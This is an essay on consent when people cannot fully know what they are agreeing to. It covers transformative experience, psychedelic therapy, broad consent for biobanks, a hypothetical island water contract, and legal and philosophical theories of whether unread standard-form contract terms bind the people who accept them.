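A person can know all the risks of a choice and still not know what living with it will be like. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula gives you one chance to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one will change what you care about, so your friends may be enthusiastic only because they have already changed.

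Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes your core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child. The usual advice for big decisions is to work out how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for you, then choose the option that does best on average. Paul argues that you can't do this when the choice depends on what your new life would be like. You can't tell how good that life would be by imagining it, and your preferences may change from the ones you used to decide.

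Many philosophers think this is too pessimistic. One reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. People can also ask how the choice turned out for others, though averages can mislead. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous, and with a transformative experience it may be hard to tell which group you belong to.

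Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become. Wanting to find out could be a good reason to emigrate, but it seems a poor reason to have a child, because the child has interests too.

These arguments have become important in the debate about psychedelic therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin alongside psychotherapy. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, says that informed consent in medicine gives the doctor permission to treat the patient and helps the patient choose a treatment that fits their values. Jacobs thinks that well-prepared patients can give permission, just as a person can autonomously pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides in the hope of winning an unknown prize. But patients can't judge whether the therapy fits their values if it might change those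 values.

Jacobs's best evidence is a study of people who smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit about seven times. Those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the treatment. Jacobs doesn't conclude that doctors should refuse to offer the treatment. Doctors can't have a duty to obtain informed consent if it is impossible, but they should still get permission and warn patients that the illness they came in with may matter less to them afterwards.

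Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, accepts Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument and says that many patients can meet it without imagining the experience, if they know that their present life is bad and have evidence that the treatment usually helps. Villiger contrasts a severely depressed patient with Paul's example of a blind saxophonist considering an operation that would let him see. The saxophonist has built a life he likes around sound and touch, and the operation might disrupt it, whereas the depressed patient wants their outlook to change.

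This is close to Dougherty's reply about the diver, since the patient relies on the rough size of the risks and benefits. But it is hard to decide what to measure. Villiger cites a pooled response rate of 57% and reports that 0.9% of participants at two research centres had negative symptoms after their sessions. Jacobs cites an analysis in which 5% of participants said their values had changed for the worse and 7% said the same of their relationships. Jacobs's figures are more relevant to someone who fears becoming a different person. Villiger also warns that the favourable results come from small, closely supervised trials, and doubts that most smokers are unhappy enough with their present lives for the argument to apply to them.

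Being able to stop also matters, because people who can turn back after each step don't need to understand the whole process before they start. Villiger points out that people can reconsider ordinary psychotherapy as they go along, whereas a single psychedelic session may change them irreversibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who suggested easing into big decisions, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

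### Giving tissue to studies nobody has designed

Biobanks ask people to agree to unknown uses of their samples. Researchers may want to use a blood sample decades later in a study that nobody had thought of when it was donated. The usual solution is broad consent, which *Dynamic consent* describes as agreeing to kinds of future research instead of to each study. Broad consent is narrower than blanket consent, which *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* defines as a single consent to unrestricted future use.

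Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), broad consent can replace ordinary informed consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable private information and samples. A person therefore cannot use broad consent to sign up for unspecified drug trials.

The consent form sets the scope of the permission when the donor signs it, but doesn't specify which studies will use the sample. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Elements of Broad Consent*, the form must also describe the foreseeable risks, the possible benefits and how far records will be kept confidential, and tell donors that they can stop taking part at any time without penalty. When a researcher proposes a study, a review board checks that the donor gave broad consent, that the study falls within its scope and that privacy protections are adequate, as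 the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* explains. The researcher therefore doesn't decide alone whether the permission covers the study.

The right to stop offers less protection than it seems to. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma* lists indefinite storage and donors' limited ability to withdraw among the weaknesses of broad consent. A donor who asks a biobank to stop using a sample can't undo a study that is already finished.

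Refusing at the start has more force. Review boards can sometimes waive consent, but Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* explains that they can't waive it for someone who was offered broad consent and said no. Biobanks therefore have to track who refused. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* gives the need for a sophisticated tracking system as one reason for not using broad consent.

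Broad consent does fairly well by Dougherty's standard when the main danger is a loss of privacy, because donors can understand roughly how bad that would be without knowing anything about the studies. Heinrichs (2021), in *Advance research directives*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who agree in advance to take part in research after they develop dementia. In his view, they need to understand how the research will affect them, but not the research itself. This is almost the reverse of the minimal view, which requires people to know what will be done to them but not what might follow. Heinrichs also sees a problem that applies to biobanks. People give consent to a particular person or group, but someone who signs years in advance may not know who the researchers will be.

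Donors care about more than their own safety. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) describes a recent controversy over UK Biobank, whose data went to research on embryo screening and research with links to insurance, although donors had thought they were helping to treat disease. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a Nigerian study, 12 of 30 biomedical researchers found even blanket consent acceptable, and one said that donors don't care what happens to their samples. The same study warns that researchers might reuse samples in ways that conflict with donors' fundamental values, which can happen even when the risk of harm is low.

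Dynamic consent is meant to give donors more say by letting them use a digital system to make detailed choices about their samples and revise them over time. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* reports that this improves engagement, but that some people lack the necessary technology, others tire of being asked, and most schemes are still pilots. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a compromise in which donors would give broad consent once, hear regularly about planned and finished studies, and could withdraw from any or all of them. The biobank wouldn't have to ask for consent to each study, but donors who wanted to object would have to keep up with the updates.

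### What the islanders can accept

The islanders' first clause leaves the choice of method to the company. Those who signed without reading are responsible for much of what they missed, provided the company gave them a readable account of reasonable length. Those who read it and couldn't follow the engineering can still accept the risks of the existing machines, but they need to know roughly how often the supply might fail, how likely it is to make people ill, and where else they could get water. If the company's engineers can estimate the risks but can't explain them, the estimates may be enough, though the islanders would be wise to have someone else check them.

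When the islanders sign, nobody can estimate the risks of methods the company hasn't invented yet. If a new method turns out to be dangerous, the company can't treat the signatures as acceptance of that danger, just as the medic can't rely on the thumbs-up. Unlike the medic, the company can usually test the method on a small scale, come back with figures and ask again. Acting in people's best interests without their consent is for emergencies, and a situation isn't an emergency just because asking would be slow.

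How much uncertainty the islanders can reasonably accept also depends on how they live now. If their wells are running dry, they are more like Villiger's depressed patient, and an unfamiliar system with a good record elsewhere may be a sensible choice. If they have good wells and are happy with them, they are more like the saxophonist.

A better clause, modelled on the biobanks' approach, would name the kinds of method the company may use and the highest risk it may impose, and have outside engineers decide whether a new method qualifies. It would also require the company to tell the islanders before each change and let them refuse. But while a biobank can set aside one donor's sample, the company can't easily run separate pipes to one islander's house. If 399 people want a new water treatment and one refuses, either that person blocks it for everyone or the majority overrides them. The islanders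 would need a way to make decisions together, which individual consent can't provide.

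## When does the law hold people to terms they have not read?

Judges deciding whether someone agreed to a contract care much less about what that person understood than philosophers do. Under the objective standard of assent, a person has agreed if a reasonable observer would think so from their words and conduct. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gave the example of a car buyer who signs a document headed "contract" without reading it. A court would probably hold the buyer to its terms. The standard can also count against sellers, who can't create a contract by hiding terms in a document that nobody would take for a contract.

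The usual defence of the standard is that the other party can see only the signer's actions. If people could escape a contract by proving that they hadn't read it, nobody could rely on a signature, and careless signers could avoid terms that would bind careful ones.

### Signing without reading

The leading English case is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). L'Estrange, who ran a café, ordered a cigarette machine and signed the seller's form without reading it. The machine soon jammed. English law normally implied a promise that such goods would be fit for their purpose, but a clause in small print excluded it. L'Estrange won at first and lost on appeal. Lord Justice Scrutton held that someone who signs a contractual document is bound by it, whether or not they have read it, unless there has been fraud or misrepresentation. Lord Justice Maugham said that he regretted the result but had to follow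 the law. British courts can now strike out many such exclusions under later legislation, but the rule about signatures still applies.

American lawyers call the same idea the "duty to read". It means that not having read a contract is no excuse, though nobody can sue you for failing to read one. In *Heller Financial v. Midwhey Powder* (1989), a party blamed poor eyesight for missing a clause that fixed where disputes would be heard, and the court enforced the clause anyway. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) describes this case and a similar one, in which borrowers were bound by an adjustable-rate mortgage even though they hadn't noticed that the rate was adjustable.

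The islanders who signed without reading are therefore in the same legal position as those who studied every line. A court applying *L'Estrange* wouldn't consider whether the document was of reasonable length. Dougherty would, but the island contract would pass his test because it is only four sentences long.

### When a signature does not bind

A signer has the best chance of escaping a term if the other party misled them about it. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The assistant said the shop wouldn't accept liability for damage to the beads and sequins, but the receipt excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the court held that the shop couldn't rely on the clause, even without proof that the assistant had meant to deceive her.

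Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a misrepresentation makes a contract voidable if it was fraudulent or material, it led the signer to agree, and the signer was justified in relying on it. The last condition can be hard to meet. After Hurricane Katrina, some policyholders said a salesman had told them their insurance covered the losses they were claiming. As Wilkinson-Ryan reports, the court still held them to the written policy, because a reasonable person would have understood from its wording that the salesman's authority was limited.

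Mistake is a narrower ground for escaping a contract. If both parties were wrong about a basic assumption of the deal, and the error greatly changed what each was getting, the party who lost out can usually cancel. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), a Michigan seller agreed to sell a cow for about $80 because both sides thought she was barren. She was pregnant and worth at least $750, and the court allowed the seller to keep her. When only one party is mistaken, that party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

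None of this helps a party who bears the risk of the mistake. A contract can place that risk on one party, and so can a court if that seems reasonable. The *Restatement (Second)* also places it on anyone who knows that their knowledge is limited but treats it as good enough. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), for example, Clarissa Wood sold a jeweller a small stone for a dollar when neither of them knew what it was. It was an uncut diamond worth about $700. She offered him his dollar back with ten cents' interest, but he refused, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for him. Unlike the cow's owner, who had been wrong about the cow, Wood knew that she didn't know what the stone was and sold it anyway.

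Someone who signs an unread contract is usually in Wood's position. The law's treatment of her resembles Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle but is harsher, because Dougherty requires the person to know roughly how large the risk is, and Wood had no idea what she might be giving up. Islanders who know they don't understand the machines can't cancel merely because the machines disappoint them. They would have a better case if both sides had assumed the island's spring was sound when it had already failed underground.

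The plea of *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed", covers people who were wholly mistaken about the kind of document they were signing. It developed to protect people who couldn't read and had to trust what others told them. If the plea succeeds, the document is void, and even an innocent third party who relied on it gains no rights under it. Courts are therefore strict about the plea.

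The House of Lords set out the modern test in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970). For the plea to succeed, a signer must show that the document was radically different from the one they thought they were signing, and that they had taken reasonable care. Rose Gallie, a widow of 78, had broken her glasses and signed a document that she believed gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to his business associate, who mortgaged it and kept the money. Her plea failed because she had meant to give up the house so that her nephew could raise money on it, and the document she signed was close enough to that. An islander who thought the company's contract was a petition about the harbour might meet the first condition, but one who misjudged how much power it gave the company would not.

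Under section 211(3) of the *Restatement (Second)*, the exception best suited to standard terms, a term is not part of a standard contract if the party who supplied it has reason to believe that the other would not have signed if they had known about it. The *Restatement* accepts that customers don't ordinarily read or understand standard terms and trust the business to act in good faith. This approach resembles Karl Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent, in which signers agree in general to any unread terms that are not unreasonable.

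A customer can't easily prove what a business had reason to believe, so courts may infer it from the term itself. It counts against a term if it is bizarre, removes the substance of something the parties expressly agreed, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. The Iowa Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975). A company had bought burglary insurance, but the policy's definition of burglary covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building. Burglars left tyre tracks in the mud and damaged an inner door, but did not mark the outer one. The court held that the insurer had to pay.

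Wilkinson-Ryan says that this approach survives mainly in insurance and that courts have rejected it in most other areas. It would do little for the islanders anyway, because their contract has no small print that could hide a surprising term. The contract gives the company its powers openly, but the islanders may be surprised by how the company uses them.

### Which clicks count as agreement

The signature rule doesn't cover unsigned terms. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), a man left a bag at a station cloakroom and received a ticket with a limit on the railway's liability printed on the back. The bag disappeared. The judges sent the case back for a new trial on whether the railway had done enough to draw attention to the terms. American courts now ask much the same question about terms on websites.

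Courts readily enforce terms when a user ticks a box marked "I agree", but seldom do so when the only sign of a contract is a link at the foot of the page. The difficult cases involve a button that does something else, such as opening an account, near a notice that pressing it means accepting the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit required a reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that unambiguously showed agreement to them.

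Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020. ClassPass stopped charging her when the gyms closed in March, then resumed about a year later. She sued, and ClassPass replied that its terms required private arbitration. She had passed three screens that mentioned those terms. On the first, the notice was below an option to sign up with Facebook, where someone using an email address had no reason to look. The second said that "signing up" meant agreeing, but its only button was marked "Continue". The third showed the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now", but didn't say that pressing the button meant agreeing.

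The court held, by two votes to one, that she wasn't bound. Judge Bybee dissented, saying that she had been given three clear notices and had clicked three times. The majority replied that all three notices were faulty and that together they still didn't amount to proper notice.

The Sixth Circuit, however, held in January 2026 that Michael Dahdah's clicks on a website had bound him to arbitrate his claims against Rocket Mortgage over unwanted calls. He had been looking into refinancing his mortgage and pressed a green button marked "Calculate", above small text saying that clicking it meant consenting to the terms of use. In May, the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026) reached the opposite result for a man who had subscribed to a video service by pressing one of two large red buttons above small grey text about the terms. One judge dissented there too, because the link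 was underlined and directly below the buttons.

The law firm Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) points out that these rulings needn't conflict, since the screens were different and the courts applied different states' laws. A company can also lose on one screen and win on another. After the Ninth Circuit ruled against ClassPass, a trial judge in a later case found that customers had agreed to the company's terms on different screens, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026).

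Dahdah probably didn't understand arbitration any better than Chabolla did. The courts tested whether each user had a fair chance to notice that there were terms, which requires much less than understanding them. The Eleventh Circuit came closest to considering what the terms said when it remarked that the link could simply have read "arbitration agreement".

### How many people look

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those looked at it too briefly to read more than a small part. Wilkinson-Ryan cites an earlier version of the study, in which 55 of 120,545 visits led to the terms and the median time spent on them was 29 seconds.

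These records of what people did are better evidence than surveys, although the surveys support the same conclusion. In one survey, 89% of the University of Georgia undergraduates sampled said they did not read click-through agreements. In another, only about 4% of law students said they read standard online contracts. People may take more care over a mortgage than over a software licence, so the figures don't show that people leave every contract unread.

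Low reading rates weaken an economic argument for enforcing unread terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful shoppers can protect everyone else, because sellers who offer bad terms will lose the careful shoppers' business. This requires enough careful shoppers for a seller to notice, and one or two in a thousand seems far too few.

### Notice first, scrutiny later

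The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law. In 2012 it asked three professors to write one on consumer contracts. At their 2019 meeting, its members argued fiercely over a draft and ran out of time after approving only the definitions. They approved a revised version in 2022, and the institute published it in 2024 as the *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*.

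Under this Restatement, standard terms become part of a contract if the consumer agrees to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable chance to review them. The business has to prove this. Terms may arrive after the purchase, inside the box, if the buyer knew they were coming and can still back out without unreasonable cost.

Weise's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the “Totality of the Circumstances”* quotes the official commentary, which accepts that consumers rarely give informed consent to standard terms and concludes that courts should scrutinise the terms afterwards. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that was unfairly made and is grossly one-sided, under the doctrine of unconscionability, and they can apply rules against deception. Under these rules, for example, a seller who promises a feature in an advertisement can't take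 it back in the small print. Courts should also interpret standard terms in line with what consumers reasonably expect.

Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler disagreed with one of their advisers in 2025 about how well notice works. They say in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* that they never believed in it, because most people already know that purchases come with terms, and telling them again doesn't make them read. They included the notice requirements "halfheartedly but obediently" because courts impose them, but they wanted judges to concentrate on the terms themselves.

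They also explain why judges now pay so much attention to font sizes. The US Supreme Court made it harder to strike down arbitration clauses as unconscionable, so lower courts began to find that consumers had never agreed to them. The authors expect this protection to be short-lived, since a company can enlarge its text and recolour its links at little cost. The clearer notice may then make the terms harder to attack as unfair.

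McCoy, in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, agrees that notice doesn't work, but objects that the Restatement still lets fine print bind unsuspecting consumers once they have received it. Consumers' defences are often hard to prove, and courts have been reluctant to find terms unconscionable. Most consumers can't afford to sue, and many have signed arbitration clauses that keep them out of court and stop them from suing as a group. McCoy thinks the Restatement could have made terms harder to adopt by requiring a more active form of agreement or by presuming that certain terms are unenforceable.

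The authors could reply that their job was to describe the law as it stood. To do this, they collected every decision they could find on several disputed questions and counted how the courts had ruled. They found that courts said yes seven times as often as no when asked whether website privacy policies can be contracts. A critic who recounted found a ratio of four to one, which still favours the same rule.

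That is a fair answer to the charge that they wrote a bad rule, but not to McCoy's worry about its effects. Later scrutiny protects people only if somebody brings the term before a judge, and an arbitration clause is often meant to prevent that. Requiring more active agreement wouldn't help much either if people simply tick more boxes. McCoy's other suggestion, presuming some terms unenforceable, is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone reading them.

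### Whom people blame

Consumers may also fail to challenge a term because they think the mistake was theirs. Wilkinson-Ryan asked 100 people online about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some participants first read that the contract was two pages long, while others read that it was 15 pages long.

| Participants who agreed that... | Two pages | 15 pages |
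|---|---|---|
| it was reasonable to expect Kevin to read it | 76% | 34% |
| Kevin had consented to the fee | 86% | 82% |
| the company should explain fees some other way | 92% | 96% |
| hidden fees like this should be banned | 82% | 88% |

Participants also blamed Kevin about equally in both versions, by an average of 5.48 out of 7 for the short contract and 5.28 for the long one. Many people therefore thought it unreasonable to expect him to read 15 pages, but still thought he had consented and was at fault for not reading them. When participants later saw both versions, they blamed him a little less for the long contract, but their views on whether he should have read it differed much more between the two.

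Wilkinson-Ryan argues that people judge consent differently once something has gone wrong and they are looking for someone to blame. If so, a useless notice can do harm, because it makes the consumer look responsible. The study was small. The fee was also trivial, and people might be kinder to someone who had lost a house. Still, the study suggests that popular opinion is closer to *L'Estrange* than one might expect.

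### Rules that do not depend on reading

European law relies less on how the consumer agreed. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. The rest of the contract remains binding if it can continue without the unfair term. Courts can't use this test to review the price or the main subject of the deal if the wording is plain. They must look for unfair terms even when the consumer hasn't raised the point, and consumer organisations can challenge terms in general use. These last two rules partly answer McCoy's objection that few consumers can fight their own cases.

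Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose a different solution in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014). They think failing to read terms matters only when the terms are worse than people expect. Under their proposal, large companies would have to survey their customers regularly about what they believe the contract contains. Any term worse than customers expected would be binding only if the company put it in a standard warning box, while the other terms would be binding even in the small print. Ayres and Schwartz tested the method on Facebook's terms and found that users' expectations were accurate in some respects and too favourable in others.

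This proposal is more practical than asking a judge to guess what a business had reason to believe, as section 211(3) does. People are also more likely to read a short list of unexpectedly harsh terms than a whole contract, though Bar-Gill and colleagues would probably doubt that many would read even the list. But the proposal gives the least protection to customers who already expect the worst, since a harsh term wouldn't surprise them.

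It also works only where people have expectations to measure. A survey might show that most islanders assume they can leave the contract after a few years, and the company would then have to state in the box that the contract has no end date. But most islanders would have to guess if they were asked which methods the company might use to purify their water in twenty years.

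## Is agreeing to unread terms a kind of consent?

Under the duty to read, courts enforce terms that hardly anyone has looked at. One defence is that signers do agree to those terms. Another is that trade would be slower if courts let people out of them. On the first view, a company has the same kind of claim on a signer that a friend has on someone who promised to help with a move. On the second, unread terms are more like parking rules, and a legislature could change them without overriding anyone's choice.

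Public Citizen's *Ching Paper*, which reproduces an abstract by the law professor Kenneth Ching, describes scholarly views ranging from the claim that signers consent to everything except the radically unexpected to the claim that they consent only to what they specifically negotiated. Ching suggests that they consent to pay the market price. That is probably what most buyers have in mind, but it may leave open whether an islander who pays the going rate for water has also given up her right to sue.

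### Llewellyn's blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the American code on commercial sales, gave the best-known answer in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). Suppose someone buys a washing machine on credit after haggling over the price and the delivery date. In Llewellyn's view, the buyer gives specific assent to those terms and to the general type of deal, a purchase by instalments. The buyer doesn't know about a late-payment clause on the back of the form and so gives no specific assent to it, but does give blanket assent to the form as a whole. Blanket assent doesn't cover terms that are unreasonable or indecent, or that undercut the ordinary meaning of what the parties negotiated.

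Llewellyn's account fairly describes what many signers do. The buyer knows there is a form, assumes it is standard, and would rather get the machine soon than study the form. The account can also explain why some terms drop out while the rest survive. A term that lets the shop deliver a tumble dryer instead would drop out because it contradicts something the buyer did agree to.

The limit on unreasonable terms is harder to attribute to the buyer's consent. Few people signing a form think about which terms would be unreasonable, so in practice a judge decides. The judge could refuse to enforce those terms without mentioning assent. Llewellyn's account also fits negotiated deals better than click-through agreements. Someone who buys a $3 app has negotiated nothing and knows only the price and roughly what the app does, so there are few agreed terms for an unread one to undermine.

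In *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, Feldman (2014) found that American courts, too, have ruled both ways on whether take-it-or-leave-it contracts involve mutual assent at all.

### Barnett's sealed envelope

Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, traces much of the hostility to standard terms to the idea that a contract is a promise. A customer who has never heard of arbitration can hardly have promised to arbitrate. Barnett (2011), in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent*, separates promising to do something from agreeing to be legally responsible for not doing it. Someone who promises to bring a cake to a party has normally done only the first. People make a contract by communicating that they intend to be legally bound, which Barnett calls "consent". He uses the word in a special sense, since this consent need not give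 anyone permission to do anything and doesn't depend on what the signer privately thinks.

His case for unread terms begins with an imagined promise to his dearest friend. He tells the friend to write down whatever the friend wants him to do and seal it in an envelope, and he promises to do it. The promise is coherent even though he doesn't know what the paper says, because he knows that he is committing himself and to whom, and the words on the paper determine what he must do. Soldiers make a similar commitment when they promise to obey orders they haven't heard yet. The American enlistment oath, which Schlueter quotes in *The Enlistment Contract*, includes a promise to obey the orders of the president and of appointed officers, "according to regulations".

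If people can promise to do something without knowing what it is, they can also agree to be legally bound by terms without knowing what they say. Clicking "I agree" next to a link to the terms communicates an intention to be bound. The company can treat the click as agreement even though both sides know the customer hasn't opened the link.

Barnett argues that signers don't agree to radically unexpected terms. Suppose he promises a friend that he will do whatever is written in a sealed envelope. If the task is to help build a garden wall, or to make a loan he would rather not make, he has to do it. He wouldn't have to burn down a house, because the friend can't reasonably have thought he was offering that. This limit comes from the same objective standard that binds the signer in the first place, whereas Llewellyn's approach requires a judge to decide what is reasonable.

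The limit still lets companies enforce many unread terms. Barnett defends the US Supreme Court's approach in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), which held a passenger from Washington State to a clause on her ticket that required her to sue in Florida. He also approves of *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), in which a court enforced an arbitration clause that came in the box with the buyers' computer. But he accepts that judges may examine some standard terms more closely than negotiated ones.

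In the Federalist Society talk *Are You Bound by a Form You Didn't Read*, Barnett describes refinancing his house. He thinks there is only a very small risk that the papers contain something he will later object to, so reading them all isn't worth his time. Lenders make the same deal thousands of times and can afford lawyers to check every word, while a borrower makes it once. He therefore thinks the law should require standard terms to match what people without lawyers would expect, and companies should have to point out any surprising term. Car-rental agents do this when they emphasize who pays for damage.

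Barnett believes the law generally works this way already. But outside insurance, American courts have mostly refused to strike out a term because the customer wouldn't have expected it, which would make signing without reading riskier than he supposes. Expectations can also shift in the companies' favour. Once every phone company requires arbitration, it is hard to call the clause radically unexpected, so an industry can make a harsh term binding if enough companies adopt it.

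Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* (2026), defends the courts by noting how often contract law binds people who know only part of what they are agreeing to. Someone who knowingly takes a chance, like the woman who sold her uncut diamond for a dollar, can't plead mistake. A contract can also incorporate a separate document that the signer never saw. Barnes concludes that critics should stop attacking consent and ask legislatures to regulate particular bad terms. Barnes's examples show that the duty to read isn't unusual within contract law, but not that people who sign unread terms have agreed to them in any sense that matters outside it.

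### Radin's reply that nobody agreed

Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) starts with John selling Sally his bicycle for $120. Both know what they are exchanging and want the exchange. Radin calls this kind of dealing World A. In World B, a company sends out a form that removes the customer's legal rights, and the customer either doesn't notice or can't do anything about it. Radin argues that courts enforce World B forms only by stretching the word "agreement" to cover them.

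Radin's clearest case is "sheer ignorance," in which people lose a right without knowing that anything is happening. She compares it to a case in which a hospital, without telling a patient, used cells removed from his body to develop a profitable therapy. She would have courts declare mass-market boilerplate invalid as a whole and apply the ordinary background law instead. Companies that used boilerplate to strip people of basic rights would also have to pay damages, as they do for other deliberate wrongs.

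*Boilerplate and Consent* (Kim 2014) defends Radin and shows that she classes clicking "I agree" without reading as "problematic consent". She distinguishes this from sheer ignorance because the person clicking knows that some sort of agreement is taking place. Radin also holds that people shouldn't be able to sell certain rights at all, however well they understand the deal. Her case against arbitration clauses can therefore hold even if the customer consented in some weak sense.

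Ben-Shahar (2014), in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, replies that John and Sally don't know the terms of their contract either. If the bicycle's wheel falls off, the law supplies rules about warranties, injuries and compensation that neither of them has heard of. A standard treatise on American sales law spends 325 pages on product warranties alone, whereas a clause that limits the buyer to repair or replacement is short and clear. Without boilerplate, people would be just as ignorant of the terms that replaced it.

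Kim answers that complexity matters when it hides something harmful. Courts and elected legislatures make background rules, usually to reflect what reasonable people in that position would want, whereas one side's lawyers write boilerplate. Sally can lose nothing by not knowing a fair rule, so ignorance alone can't be what makes boilerplate objectionable. This is a good answer, but it shifts the complaint from consent to what the terms say and who wrote them. Ben-Shahar similarly calls consumers' ignorance a distraction from Radin's real aim of guaranteeing certain rights.

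Ben-Shahar's other main reply is that a company that offers fewer legal rights saves money and can charge less, and that many people would choose the discount, just as they buy cheap nonrefundable air tickets. He quotes the law professor James J. White, who thinks almost everyone would agree to arbitrate "for a nickel or a dime". Kim objects that nobody has shown that companies pass the savings on, and that companies almost never let customers choose between a cheaper contract and a fairer one. Neither gives figures that would settle the argument. Even if prices do fall, that would show only that many customers are better off, not that they agreed.

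Feldman objects that Radin has revived the discredited subjective theory, which makes a contract depend on what the parties privately thought. He thinks existing law, including the doctrine of unconscionability, already protects consumers better than she acknowledges. But Radin's supporters don't need to appeal to private thoughts, because a reasonable observer knows that almost nobody opens the link to the terms, and might therefore doubt that a click expresses agreement to each of them.

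### What both parties meant

Robin Kar and Radin developed that thought in *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019). According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Kar and Radin Article*, they draw on Paul Grice, as Millum and Bromwich do, and separate what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Kar and Radin think a contract contains only the meaning the parties share, and that a court should ask whether each piece of boilerplate contributes to that meaning. If it doesn't, they call it "pseudo-contract", a set of obligations that one side created alone.

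Kim found a good test case on the website of a shop called Accessory Town, whose terms barred customers from making any complaint or public comment about a transaction and required them to pay at least $200 if they did. Under the method, a court would start with what the shop and the customer plainly told each other, such as the item, the price and the delivery address. It would then ask what the customer could reasonably take the shop to be adding by linking to its terms. A shop assistant at a counter who wanted to charge $200 for a bad review would have to say so, because otherwise no customer would suspect it. The term on the website has a clear meaning, but the shop never conveyed it to the customer, so the term adds nothing to the contract. A "no refunds" notice beside the price would be different, because the customer could be expected to see it and understand why it was there.

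Every theory so far gets rid of the $200 charge. They come apart over ordinary terms that the customer hasn't read:

| | $200 charge for complaining | Arbitration clause behind a link |
|---|---|---|
| Llewellyn | Outside blanket assent | Binding if it is reasonable |
| Barnett | Too unexpected to bind | Usually binding |
| Radin | Invalid | Invalid |
| Kar and Radin | Adds no shared meaning | Binding only if the parties' exchange conveyed it |

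Barnett could accept Kar and Radin's method and still reach his own result. The company and the customer both know there are terms behind the link, so perhaps they share the thought "and the usual terms apply, whatever they are". Barnett says that one party can rely on the outward meaning of another's words only if it actually understood them that way. A company that knows its customers don't read the terms can't believe they have each one in mind, but it can believe they have accepted the terms in general. The remaining disagreement is whether general acceptance is enough to make a particular clause part of the contract. Kar and Radin think it isn't, because otherwise a company could add as much as it liked without telling anyone anything.

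Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, apply the method to online privacy policies. Scholars have mostly argued about whether these policies are contracts, and American courts tend to treat them as contracts once users agree. Kar and Yu think this is the wrong question because either answer goes too far. Treating the whole policy as a contract lets companies collect and sell personal information based on text that nobody read, but treating none of it as one would stop people from making real agreements about their own information.

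Suppose a weather app asks for a user's location to show the local forecast, and the user taps "yes". Deep in its policy, the company also claims a right to sell the location to advertisers. The shared meaning covers the forecast but not the sale. Kar and Yu use the same approach for disputes about how much of a policy belongs to the contract, for clauses that let a company change its policy without users' agreement, and for boilerplate that conflicts with what users were led to believe. They argue that courts could do this without new legislation, because courts already interpret contracts by looking for the parties' common meaning.

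How much the method helps users depends on the background law. If an arbitration clause is removed from a contract, the customer can go to court as usual. But removing the advertisers' clause protects the user only if another law forbids the sale, and parts of the United States may have no such law. Kar and Yu present their approach as an addition to other privacy protections, and this limit is a good reason to treat it as one.

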